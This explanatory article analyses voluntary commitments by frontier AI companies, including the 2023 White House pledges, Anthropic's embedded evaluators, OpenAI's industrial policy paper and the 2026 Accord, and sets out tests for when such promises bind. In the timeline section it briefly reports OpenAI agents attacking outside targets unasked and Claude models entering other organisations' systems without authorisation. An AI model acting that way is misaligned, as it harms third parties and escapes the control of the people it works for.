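# Voluntary industry proposals for governing frontier AI: binding commitments and pilot programmes

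## What AI companies publish about governing AI

Voluntary industry proposals for governing frontier AI are texts in which the companies that build it set out how they or governments should handle it. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the term also covers the few companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. In some of these texts, a company sets rules for its own testing and releases. In others, it asks legislatures for new laws, invites comments by email or offers research grants. A proposal is voluntary if no law required the company to make it, whether or not anyone can enforce it afterwards.

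In July 2023 seven companies gave the US government a set of safety commitments. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, quotes the full text, which aims the commitments at models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". This definition compares models with one another and sets no fixed level of capability, so the models it covers change as the frontier advances.

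### Why developers write policy

One reason for AI companies to draft rules before legislatures do is the belief that AI is advancing much faster than political institutions respond. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. He writes that in only four years, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

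A company that slows down alone may lose customers and investors to rivals that do not. Amodei (2026) warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that such a "race to the bottom" makes the risks of AI more acute. A developer can try to escape the race by asking the state to bind everyone, as Amodei does. He commits Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators and calls on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. He also wants companies to agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, but concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support.

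A developer can also try to influence its rivals by example. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "Race to the Top" and describes how it works in hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done this, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is Amodei's recollection of his own recruiting as a chief executive.

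Critics point to Anthropic's financial interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei is asking the industry to slow down while running the company that is currently winning the race, and that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. Karpf asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, a question that remains even if Amodei's worry is genuine. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's advocacy of regulation has brought accusations of "regulatory capture", meaning that a firm bends regulation to its own advantage. Readers can't determine the company's motives from what it publishes, since a sincere company and a calculating one could publish the same text, but they can check what the text obliges the company to do.

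Governments also want companies to publish commitments, because an administration can collect promises faster than it can get a statute passed. When the White House announced the 2023 commitments, it said that it was also drafting an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. Ee and O'Brien left open whether the commitments would lead to regulation or block it. The White House said in July 2024 that President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in autumn 2023, had built on them. By 2026 a different administration was using promises in place of rules. According to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme in June of that year for the government to examine frontier models before release. In September he endorsed what he called corporate "self-policing".

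### Four kinds of text

In a policy paper, a company proposes what governments, employers and others should do about advanced AI. OpenAI describes the ideas in its paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) as "intentionally early and exploratory" and "a starting point for discussion". The paper contains 20 proposals for others to carry out, including a public wealth fund (a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens). OpenAI's own commitments were much smaller. It opened an email address for feedback, set up a pilot programme of fellowships and research grants, and planned discussions at a new venue in Washington. The grants were worth up to $100,000 in cash and $1 million in API credits (prepaid use of OpenAI's models). By 9 June the company had received more than 400 responses, and it stopped taking submissions through the email address.

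A safety policy, also called a frontier safety framework, is a company's published rules for itself on testing, securing and releasing its models. It usually requires the company to have certain safeguards in place if tests show that a model has reached a certain dangerous capability. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* summarises Anthropic's version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as requiring the company to add safeguards as models reach specified thresholds of capability and risk. Enough companies now have such a policy that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, keeps a running comparison of the components they share. These requirements sound stronger than anything in OpenAI's paper, but the company writes them itself and, unless it has given those jobs to someone else, also runs the tests and decides whether a model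 has reached the threshold.

A pledge is a company's public promise, whether or not anyone can enforce it. Companies sometimes make pledges jointly to a government. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises. They promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to protect their unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They also promised to share information about risks, make it easier for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. The other three promises covered public reporting, research on harms to society, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

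Ee and O'Brien found that the companies promised to test their models but did not say how the results would affect the decision to release them. A company could run every promised test, get alarming results, release the model anyway and still have kept its promise. The companies also agreed to release model weights "only when intended", but did not explain how they would decide to release them.

Unlike the other texts, an agreement with an outside evaluator has a second party who can act under it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. Outside assessors who work inside an AI company with this kind of access are called embedded evaluators. Anthropic says it wants to account for its decisions in public but cannot publish everything behind them, because some of the material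 would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can examine that material and report their conclusions. An earlier precedent dates from August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported that the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release.

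A single document can contain both commitments and proposals. Amodei's September essay has three steps. The first, on embedded evaluators, is Anthropic's own pledge, made with the words "unilaterally committing to this step now". The second and third, on coordination among companies in democracies and then among governments, are proposals that need other people to act. His November sequel pairs five principles for legislation with voluntary actions that Anthropic has already taken and hopes "to formalize over time". Classifying the September essay as a whole would either credit Anthropic with two promises it did not make or miss the one it did, so it is more accurate to classify each sentence separately.

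### From the 2023 commitments to the Accord

The main events so far are these:

- 21 July 2023: Seven companies make their commitments to the White House. By July 2024, when Apple joins, there are 16 signatories.
- May 2024: At an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies, several of them from outside the United States, promise to publish safety policies for severe risks.
- 6 April 2026: OpenAI publishes its industrial policy paper.
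- 12 September 2026: Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, replies that his company will also give independent evaluators employee-like access.
- 29 September 2026: President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), a one-page voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards.
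- 3 December 2026: The White House meets the signatories and announces the first dates for carrying out the Accord.

Half of these dates fall within twelve weeks in late 2026. Amodei names two developments that changed his mind about pace. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. (Hugging Face hosts AI models.) According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic had also reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident.

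The list of signatories changed between the 2023 and 2026 White House pledges. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed both. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023, but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the 2026 meeting and did not sign. A law would have covered both companies without their agreement.

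### What a company has promised, and to whom

A company's proposal for how it should be governed raises three questions: what the company has promised, to whom, and who holds more power afterwards. The promise is usually clear from the wording. If a company writes "we will admit an auditor by 31 December", anyone can ask for the auditor's name on 1 January, and if there is none, the company has broken its word. A company that writes "we welcome feedback on auditing" could keep its word without ever admitting an auditor, even if all the feedback favoured audits.

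One announcement can contain both styles. According to the White House statement of 3 December, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the six companies agreed to "hire an external auditor" by 31 December 2026 and "will aim to" have an independent committee of the board meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. A company that has not hired an auditor by the end of December will have missed a deadline, but if its committee has not met by the end of January, it can reply that it aimed to hold the meeting. The wording is the White House's, so a company could dispute that it agreed to these commitments in that form.

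It matters to whom a company makes a commitment, because someone has to notice a breach and care about it. OpenAI addressed its paper to the public, and no member of the public has a claim on OpenAI if the ideas are not adopted. The signatories of the Accord made their promise to a president who, as Hindustan Times reported, called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. METR is in a better position because it has a working arrangement with Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risk, and that METR may publicly question any redaction the company requires.

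Whether a commitment shifts power is the hardest thing to tell from its text, because even a firm promise can leave power unchanged. An auditor hired by 31 December may see a great deal or very little, and may or may not be free to publish. The auditor almost certainly lacks a decision right, which is the authority to settle a question and to say no without another party's consent. Even METR, with its unusually deep access, can only examine and report, while Anthropic still decides what to train and release. Anthropic also kept some control over the reporting. Before METR published its first findings under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

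## What makes a commitment binding

A binding commitment is a promise to do something specific that the company cannot drop at will, because someone else can detect a breach and penalise it. Lawyers usually reserve the term for promises that a court will enforce, but the wider sense suits AI companies better because breaking a promise can harm a company even when nobody can sue over it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly defines commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that reneging is either impossible or costly. It calls a commitment credible when others believe that the promisor will follow through. A company might face a heavy penalty that outsiders don't know about, which would make its commitment binding but not credible, or it might be trusted to keep a promise that it could break without penalty.

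### Six tests

Suppose an AI company publishes this promise: "Before we release a new model, an outside laboratory will test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and we will publish the laboratory's report within 30 days of release." Whether this promise binds the company depends on six criteria.

1. A named party owes the act. Here it is the company. If the sentence had begun "Developers should", nobody in particular would owe anything.
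2. The act is definite. An outside test and a published report are definite enough. The last of the 2023 White House commitments, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) summarises it, included "prioritizing progress on society's greatest challenges". It is hard to think of a research budget so small that it would clearly break that promise.
3. The act has a date or a trigger. The release is the trigger, and the 30 days supply the date. The capability thresholds in safety policies are triggers too, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the promises attached to them "if-then commitments". In 2025 several developers could not rule out that further evaluation would show a model to have crossed a threshold, so a good trigger also settles what happens in cases of doubt.
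4. Outsiders can see whether the company did it. They can look for the report. Had the company promised only to run a test, they would have to take its word.
5. Someone other than the company can invoke the promise, meaning that they can demand performance and get a hearing. A customer with a contract could do this, and so could a regulator. The example names nobody.
6. Breaking the promise, or withdrawing it, costs the company more than it gains.

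The example passes the first four tests on its wording alone. Whether it passes the last two depends on the company's contracts, the law and how much money is at stake.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

International lawyers met a version of this problem long before AI companies did. No world government enforces treaties, yet some treaties constrain states far more than others. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, sort agreements along three dimensions. Obligation is the degree to which law binds the parties, so that they must answer for their conduct under legal rules and procedures. Precision is the degree to which the rules define the required conduct unambiguously. Delegation is the degree to which the parties have given outsiders, such as courts, the authority to interpret the rules, apply them and settle disputes. An agreement can be strong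 on one dimension and weak on another, as some of their examples illustrate:

| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization rules on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Early European competition law | High | Low | High |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
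| Helsinki Final Act on European security (1975) | Low | High | Low |

The tests for a definite act and for a date or trigger together make up what Abbott and colleagues call precision. The requirement that a named party owe the act belongs with obligation, though they count only legal obligation. A company's public promise therefore scores low on their scale, no matter how much breaking it would hurt the company. Delegation overlaps with the power to invoke a promise, but a court with full authority to decide a dispute cannot help people who have no right to bring a case before it. Abbott and colleagues note that in international law only a state injured by the breach may complain.

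Their scheme deliberately leaves out compliance, because a definition that included it would make it impossible to ask whether legalization improves compliance. The test of cost calls for the same caution. If a binding commitment is defined as one that costs more to break than to keep, the finding that companies keep their binding commitments is close to circular. A researcher who wants to know whether clear wording or outside monitoring makes companies keep their promises has to score the promises on the other five tests and then look separately at what the companies did.

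Precise wording also does not guarantee that a commitment will change behaviour. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A sign reading "drive slowly" may bring them down to 40, while a speed limit of 55 will not slow them. Similarly, an AI company that already tests its models for four weeks could promise exactly two weeks of testing, enforced by an auditor and a heavy fine. The promise would be binding but would not increase testing.

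### Credible commitment

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* why anyone would want to be bound. He imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Telling the seller that $16,000 is his limit is useless, because she knows it isn't true. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000 or else forfeit $5,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than he thinks the house is worth. $16,000 is now his real limit, and once the seller sees the bet, she can only accept that price or lose the sale.

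Promises work the same way, except that they aim to reassure the other side. Schelling points out that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, because no one would have reason to rely on its word. An AI company that binds itself likewise gives up some freedom in the hope of getting something back, such as customers' trust or similar restraint from rivals. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) writes that before Schelling, an influential branch of game theory had avoided the question of what makes a commitment binding by assuming that players could make any firm commitment they liked.

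Schelling describes a house buyer who bets a third person that he won't pay more than a set price. The seller can try to undo this commitment by offering the third person a small sum to release the buyer. A commitment therefore holds only as long as the people who can waive it refuse to. Schelling's remedy is to bet with so many people that the seller can't pay them all off. For an AI company, that would mean owing the same promise to several parties who don't depend on it or on one another. If it owed the promise to only one government department, it would need to persuade only that department to release it.

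Schelling also explains that vague promises carry little weight because any loophole the other side can see lowers its confidence before the moment of decision. He had spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, as he recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, and one of his examples comes from the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Europe after the Second World War. In 1950 its administrators announced that countries with sound policies would get larger allotments and the others smaller ones. This plan "suffered from implausibility", he writes, because they had not fixed the base figures from which they would add or subtract, so nobody could have told afterwards whether a country had been rewarded or penalised.

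Schelling suggests tying a bargain to something outsiders can observe when they can't observe what they care about. For example, an employer who cannot measure a salesman's effort pays a commission on sales. Similarly, a company can't prove that it tested a model conscientiously, but it can promise a set number of testing days, a named laboratory and a published report. However, it could deliver all of these and still test carelessly.

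### When keeping a promise pays

What makes many agreements enforceable, Schelling argues, is that the value of future dealings outweighs the momentary gain from cheating. An inequality puts the idea in general form. Let g be what a company gains by breaking a promise, p the chance that someone establishes the breach, and L what the company then loses. On average, a breach costs the company p × L. Keeping the promise therefore pays if

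p × L ≥ g

Suppose a company could earn an extra $500 million by skipping a promised test and releasing a model three months early. If there is only a 10% chance that anyone establishes the breach, an established breach must cost the company at least $5 billion to offset the gain, because a tenth of $5 billion is $500 million. If outside monitoring raises the chance to 80%, a loss of $625 million is enough.

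Visibility and penalties can therefore partly replace each other, so a government unwilling to impose multibillion-dollar fines can get the same effect from smaller fines and better inspection. Improving visibility reduces the necessary loss most when visibility is low. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 halves the necessary loss, a reduction of $2.5 billion, whereas raising p from 0.8 to 1 reduces it by only $125 million.

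Penalties and detection can only partly replace each other, for two reasons. First, if a breach is certain to stay hidden, p is zero and no penalty gives the company a reason to keep its word. Even if exposure is certain, the loss still has to match the gain. Second, there is a limit to what a company can lose. Schelling mentions the contractor who can't make a convincing promise because he has no assets to pay damages. Similarly, if it takes a $5 billion fine to deter a breach at p = 0.1, a start-up worth $3 billion cannot lose enough, and only better monitoring could hold it to its promise.

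A breach has consequences for a company only if someone notices it, proves it and acts on the proof. If the chances of these steps are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, the chance that all three happen is 0.1. For that combined chance to reach 0.8, each step must have a chance of at least 0.8. An outside evaluator with deep access to the company can make it much more likely that someone notices a breach, but the combined chance stays low if nobody is willing or able to act on the evaluator's report.

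The gain from breaking a promise also changes over time. A company might promise to delay any model that fails a safety test at a time when a delay would cost it $50 million. Two years later, a rival is about to release a similar model and the same delay would cost $5 billion. The promise no longer binds the company, even though the wording, the monitoring and the fine haven't changed.

### Law, company constitutions and reputation

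The loss L can come from three places, of which the law is the most familiar. A company may have legal obligations under a contract or statute, or because of what it has told customers. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) points out that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, has acted against unsubstantiated claims about AI without needing an AI-specific law. A voluntary safety promise could expose a company to similar action if it misled customers. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes another legal route, negligence. Courts deciding whether a company took reasonable care often look at what similar companies do. If most frontier developers keep a promise to test for some danger, a developer that skips the test may find it harder to defend itself after an accident,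 even if it never made the promise.

The right to sue can expire, as it did in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI. Musk, a co-founder who now runs the rival xAI, accused the company of manipulating him into giving $38 million to a nonprofit and then attaching a for-profit business to it. *OpenAI defeats Elon Musk's lawsuit, removes obstacle to IPO* (Seetharaman, Stempel and Bensinger, 2026) reported that in May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. He had three years to bring the claim, and OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had known of its plans for several years before he filed in August 2024. The jury was advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the claims "as untimely", according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. The verdict concerned only timing, so it did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise.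 Musk said that he would appeal.

A company's own constitution, meaning its charter, ownership structure and rules on who appoints and dismisses the executives, can also deter it from breaking a commitment. In Schelling's example, a board authorises an agent to pay no more than $16,000 for a purchase, and the directors can't meet again for several months. The agent can't offer more because only the board can change the limit. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation controls the business. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026) reported that the company agreed to this in its 2025 restructuring, after months of tense exchanges with a state attorney general's office. Such control affects decision-makers personally, so a breach that earns the company $500 million may still not be worthwhile for a chief executive who would lose the job over it. It works only if the controlling body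 is willing to use its power, and people who sit on both boards may not be. The company can also try to rewrite its constitution, although OpenAI's months of negotiation indicate that this takes time and effort if a public official has a say in it.

Reputation is the last source of binding force, and for many voluntary promises it is the only one. Schelling calls it a potent means of commitment, provided the public knows both what the company promised and what it did. Wildeford argues similarly that AI companies face minimal immediate repercussions for withdrawing a pledge, and perhaps none if governments and the public stop watching. He cites Google, which announced in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance and formally dropped the pledge in 2025.

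Reputation may also restrain frontier AI companies least when the stakes are highest. A good reputation is valuable because it helps a company in future dealings, but some people at these companies believe that the first to build a much more capable system could gain a decisive lead. A company convinced of this may consider its customers' goodwill in five years unimportant compared with winning.

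The three costs add up, each weighted by its own probability. In the earlier example, the company can gain $500 million. If it has a 0.5 probability of paying $200 million in damages and a 0.3 probability of losing $1 billion in business, its expected loss is $100 million plus $300 million, or $400 million, which is too little to make the promise hold. If a duty to publish test reports raised the probability of losing the business to 0.4, the expected loss would reach $500 million and the promise would just hold. A modest legal duty can therefore work mainly through its effect on the company's reputation.

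### Hard cases

A promise binds a company only as much as the cheaper way out of it, whether that is breaking the promise or deleting it. Suppose a company makes a precise promise that it can amend overnight. While the promise stands, outsiders can check it and protest at any breach. But if the company wants to release a model on Tuesday without the promised test, it can delete the promise on Monday and avoid a breach. If breaking the promise would cost the company $500 million on average and deleting it would cost $40 million in bad publicity, the company will delete it, and outsiders should treat the promise as a $40 million commitment.

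The amendment clause, which sets out who may change a policy, how, and with what notice, is therefore as important as the promise itself. Requiring six months' notice would prevent a company from deleting a promise without warning and give customers and regulators time to react. Most arms control agreements include a clause, quoted by Abbott and colleagues, that lets a state leave if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state judges this for itself, so the clause is weak, but its drafters meant it as a limit because states might otherwise have claimed an unconditional right to leave. A company could similarly agree to drop a promise only for reasons listed in advance, and to publish its reasoning before the change takes effect.

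A vague statutory duty, such as "take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm", does not specify a definite act, yet it may bind a company more tightly than a page of exact promises. The Sherman Act, the American competition statute, prohibits conspiracies "in restraint of trade" and leaves the courts to decide what that covers. Abbott and colleagues rank this combination of vague wording and strong courts as nearly equal to the hardest law, because each ruling makes the rule more precise. Without a court, the party bound by the duty usually interprets it. The labour agreement attached to the North American trade pact of the 1990s required governments to "provide for high labor standards", which a government could interpret almost however it liked. A company has the same freedom when its own safety policy is vague.

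Parties may demand precise wording to limit a judge's discretion. *The Concept of International Delegation* observes that precision may indicate a high level of legalization but a low level of delegation. In the 1998 negotiations over the charter of the International Criminal Court, the United States asked for clear and specific definitions of every crime to avoid giving the court broad authority. AI companies that ask legislatures for exact definitions may want to know what the law requires of them, or they may want to leave a regulator nothing to interpret.

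Conditional promises are the most awkward case. One common form is a promise to act "if our competitors do the same", and that condition can be reasonable. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing laboratories and finds that a rule reduces risk less when it binds only some of them than when it binds them all. In this model, most of the extra danger from racing comes from the contest for the prize. Removing that contest first closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in the probability of catastrophe between racing and coordinated laboratories. The figure depends on assumptions, including that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

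Two companies that each promise to pause if the other does can wait for each other indefinitely without breaking their word. The condition can also serve as a permanent excuse, since there will nearly always be a competitor that has not joined. A usable conditional promise therefore has to name the competitors, define what counts as doing the same, and let an outsider decide whether the condition holds. The 1994 climate convention, which Abbott and colleagues cite as an example, leaves that decision to the states themselves. It requires them to limit emissions after considering their own "development priorities, objectives, and circumstances".

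In Schelling's example, two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does, but neither wants to go first. They can solve this by dividing the sum into many small contributions and taking turns, so that neither ever risks more than one instalment. AI companies could likewise start with small steps, such as exchanging test results, before they promise each other anything as demanding as a pause.

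*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) discusses a more formal commitment, in which each company signs a separate agreement with the same outside auditor, who tests all their frontier models. If one company's model fails, the auditor notifies everyone, and all of them pause certain research. The commitment therefore has a clear trigger and someone to invoke it. It may also break competition law, because one company's failed test would restrict what the others produce, much as a cartel restricts output. An independent auditor and objective tests would help the companies defend the arrangement, and a law requiring the pause would remove the competition law problem.

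A conditional promise can fail because of timing, even when everyone accepts the terms. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a proposal under which the United States and China would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Mutual restraint holds only if each country can respond in time when the other secretly advances. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheated in the fifth year could make the same progress faster than one that cheated in the first. Monitoring that was fast enough at the start might therefore be too slow by the end. Companies that paused training but kept buying chips would face the same problem.

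*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching devices to AI chips that would enforce a set of rules for a fixed period, during which the chips' owner could not revoke them. Each party would lock its chips on condition that the others did too. The parties would also renew well before the period ended, so a failure to renew would reveal that a party was planning to leave. In theory this passes all six tests because it makes a breach close to impossible, but it assumes that nobody can tamper with the devices.

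The remaining case is a promise described as "morally binding", as President Trump described the Accord. The Accord identifies the companies making the commitments, and hiring an outside auditor is a fairly definite act, but "robust internal controls", as quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, is much less definite. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* notes that the Accord sets no penalties. L in the inequality is therefore entirely reputational, including the company's standing with the president. That is not always negligible. Abbott and colleagues observe that states can still reproach one another and apply political pressure under non-binding agreements, and that over the years such agreements can change expectations and lead to harder ones. In the meantime, how much a company loses by breaking its word depends on whether anyone with influence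 objects.

### Binding too early

One objection is that hard commitments are a mistake in a field that changes so fast. A company that bound itself today to one particular test for biological risk might still be spending staff time on it in three years, when every model passes or fails for reasons unrelated to danger. Wildeford, who sees considerable value in voluntary commitments, points to the National Environmental Policy Act in the United States. It was meant to protect the environment, but its reviews can take more than four or five years and have held up clean-energy projects. He argues that companies should try out a practice voluntarily before a legislature writes it into law, as the early airlines did with safety standards. States often seem to agree. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) finds that they frequently prefer softer arrangements to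 the hardest available.

Review dates and agreed amendment procedures can make a binding commitment much less rigid. The ozone agreements became stricter in stages. In 1985 governments accepted a legally binding but very general convention. Two years later they added the precise rules of the Montreal Protocol, and later still a procedure for dealing with states that did not comply. An AI company could similarly make a firm commitment to have an outside laboratory test every model for biological risk, and leave the choice of tests to a technical annex that it reviews each year with the laboratory's agreement. The company could then update the tests as the science changes while remaining bound to have its models tested.

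How well a commitment binds a company depends heavily on what happens if a review ends without agreement. If the old rule lapses, the company can escape it by stalling. If the old rule continues until the parties agree on a new one, the company has a reason to negotiate, though an outdated test may stay in force for a while. When the rule guards against a catastrophe, keeping an outdated test is probably better than letting the rule lapse.

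Waiting has its own risks, as Wildeford also argues. Aviation had decades to turn voluntary practice into law, and Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law in response to a 1911 dam failure that killed 78 people. There may not be decades to do the same for AI, and the worst AI accidents might leave no chance to learn from them. The objection is therefore persuasive against locking in technical details for years at a time, but much weaker against locking in who must be tested, who can see the results and who must consent before the rules change.

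## What the policy papers propose, and who would have to act

OpenAI's April 2026 industrial policy paper makes 20 proposals in 13 pages, nearly all of which need someone other than OpenAI to act. It discusses how society should prepare for superintelligence, which Fortune (2026) defines as AI that can outperform the smartest humans. No such system exists yet (Energy Connects, *OpenAI Advocates Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending for New AI Era*).

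Industrial policy usually means that a government steers investment towards particular industries. OpenAI stretches the term to cover taxes, welfare benefits, working hours and safety audits. *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, a newsletter OpenAI issued with the paper, accepts that the case for leaving markets alone is strong in normal times, but argues that governments have more to do when a new technology brings risks and opportunities that existing institutions aren't equipped to manage.

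The verbs in the table below come from the newsletter's one-sentence summary of each proposal. OpenAI seldom says who would act, so the fourth column lists whoever has the power to do what it proposes. The first 11 proposals concern the economy, and the other nine what OpenAI calls resilience.

| No. | Proposal | OpenAI's verb | Who would have to act | What it would ask of AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
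| 1 | Worker voice in how employers use AI | Give | Employers, perhaps legislatures | The same as other employers |
| 2 | Help for workers starting AI-based businesses | Enable | Governments, lenders | Nothing stated |
| 3 | A "right to AI" | Treat | Governments, AI companies | Affordable access, at no stated price |
| 4 | A modernised tax base | Shift | Legislatures | Possibly higher taxes, at no stated rate |
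| 5 | Public wealth fund | Create | Legislatures, AI companies | A part in deciding how to seed it |
| 6 | Faster expansion of the electricity grid | Build | Governments, utilities, investors | Data centres that cover their own energy costs |
| 7 | Efficiency dividends for workers | Convert | Employers, unions, governments | The same as other employers |
| 8 | Adaptive safety nets | Ensure, define | Legislatures, benefit agencies | Nothing stated |
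| 9 | Benefits that follow workers between jobs | Decouple | Legislatures, employers, insurers | The same as other employers |
| 10 | More jobs in care and education | Expand, provide | Governments | Nothing stated |
| 11 | AI-enabled research laboratories | Build, invest | Governments, universities, investors | Nothing stated |
| 12 | Safety systems against misuse | Develop | AI companies, governments | Nothing definite |
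| 13 | Ways to verify what AI systems produce and do | Create | AI companies, standards bodies | Nothing definite |
| 14 | Audits of frontier AI | Develop, catalyze, prepare | Governments, standards bodies, auditors | Audits of a few models at some future time |
| 15 | Playbooks for containing dangerous models | Develop | AI companies, governments | A part in joint response plans |
| 16 | Mission-aligned corporate governance | Encourage | Frontier AI companies | New governance structures, if they agree |
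| 17 | Limits on government use of AI | Establish | Legislatures, agencies | Nothing stated |
| 18 | Public input into AI design | Create | AI companies, governments | Hearing the public's views |
| 19 | Incident reporting | Establish | Governments, AI companies | Sharing information about failures |
| 20 | International network of AI institutes | Build | Governments | Nothing stated |

None of the 20 proposals binds OpenAI, though some would if a legislature adopted them. A tax on profits from AI, for example, would apply to the company even if it no longer supported the idea. OpenAI's summaries of the proposals give no sum, tax rate or date, and OpenAI is not the subject of any of them. Its own undertakings (the inbox, the grants and the workshop in Washington) are separate from the list and concern discussion of the ideas.

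Every summary begins with an instruction, which can leave open who should follow it. This hardly matters for the wealth fund, since only a government can set up a national fund. It matters more for proposal 16, which reads in full: "Encourage frontier AI companies to adopt governance structures that embed public-interest accountability." OpenAI, itself a frontier AI company, suggests that someone unnamed should encourage companies like it, when it could have written "we will adopt" and described the structure. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, also notes that OpenAI states no role for government in some of the proposals.

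Legislatures would probably have to act on at least five proposals: taxes, the wealth fund, safety nets, portable benefits and limits on the government's own use of AI. OpenAI can't pass laws, so it would be unfair to blame it for a lack of progress on these. But it could start on several of the resilience proposals without any new law, by hiring an outside auditor, reporting its failures to the authorities and writing a plan for containing its own AI agents. Those agents carried out the swarm attack only a few months after the paper. A full containment playbook would still require rivals and governments to take part, because a model can spread beyond the company that built it, but OpenAI could write its own part without anyone's consent.

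### The wealth fund and who pays into it

The public wealth fund is the proposal that could cost OpenAI the most money. It would give every citizen, including those who own no shares, a stake in AI-driven growth, and it could hold a range of long-term assets. OpenAI writes that policymakers and AI companies "should work together to determine how best to seed the Fund."

That sentence proposes that AI companies join a discussion. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) described a fund "seeded partly by AI companies", which goes further than the wording. The companies could take part, conclude that taxpayers should provide all the money, and still have done everything it proposes. Alaska's oil fund has a firmer rule, since the state's constitution requires at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties to go into the fund.

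According to *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a commentary on a Financial Times report, Altman later floated giving 5% of OpenAI to a fund that would pay dividends to the government and citizens. He also suggested that other leading AI companies do the same. The Fulcrum calculated that if Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta joined in, the combined holdings would be worth around $800 billion.

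The amount and the giver are both clear in the proposal for OpenAI to give five per cent of its shares, so it is much closer to a commitment than anything in the paper. But it is only a suggestion so far, which doesn't oblige OpenAI to act, and there is no fund yet to receive the shares. If OpenAI's gift depended on its rivals matching it, one refusal could hold up the whole scheme.

The sum would also be small relative to the problem it is meant to solve. A fund of $800 billion that paid out 4% a year would distribute $32 billion, or about $95 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. According to Prospect, US workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, so the payout would replace less than 0.3% of their earnings. If the companies became ten times as valuable, each person would get about $950 a year, which many people would welcome but which would not replace a lost job.

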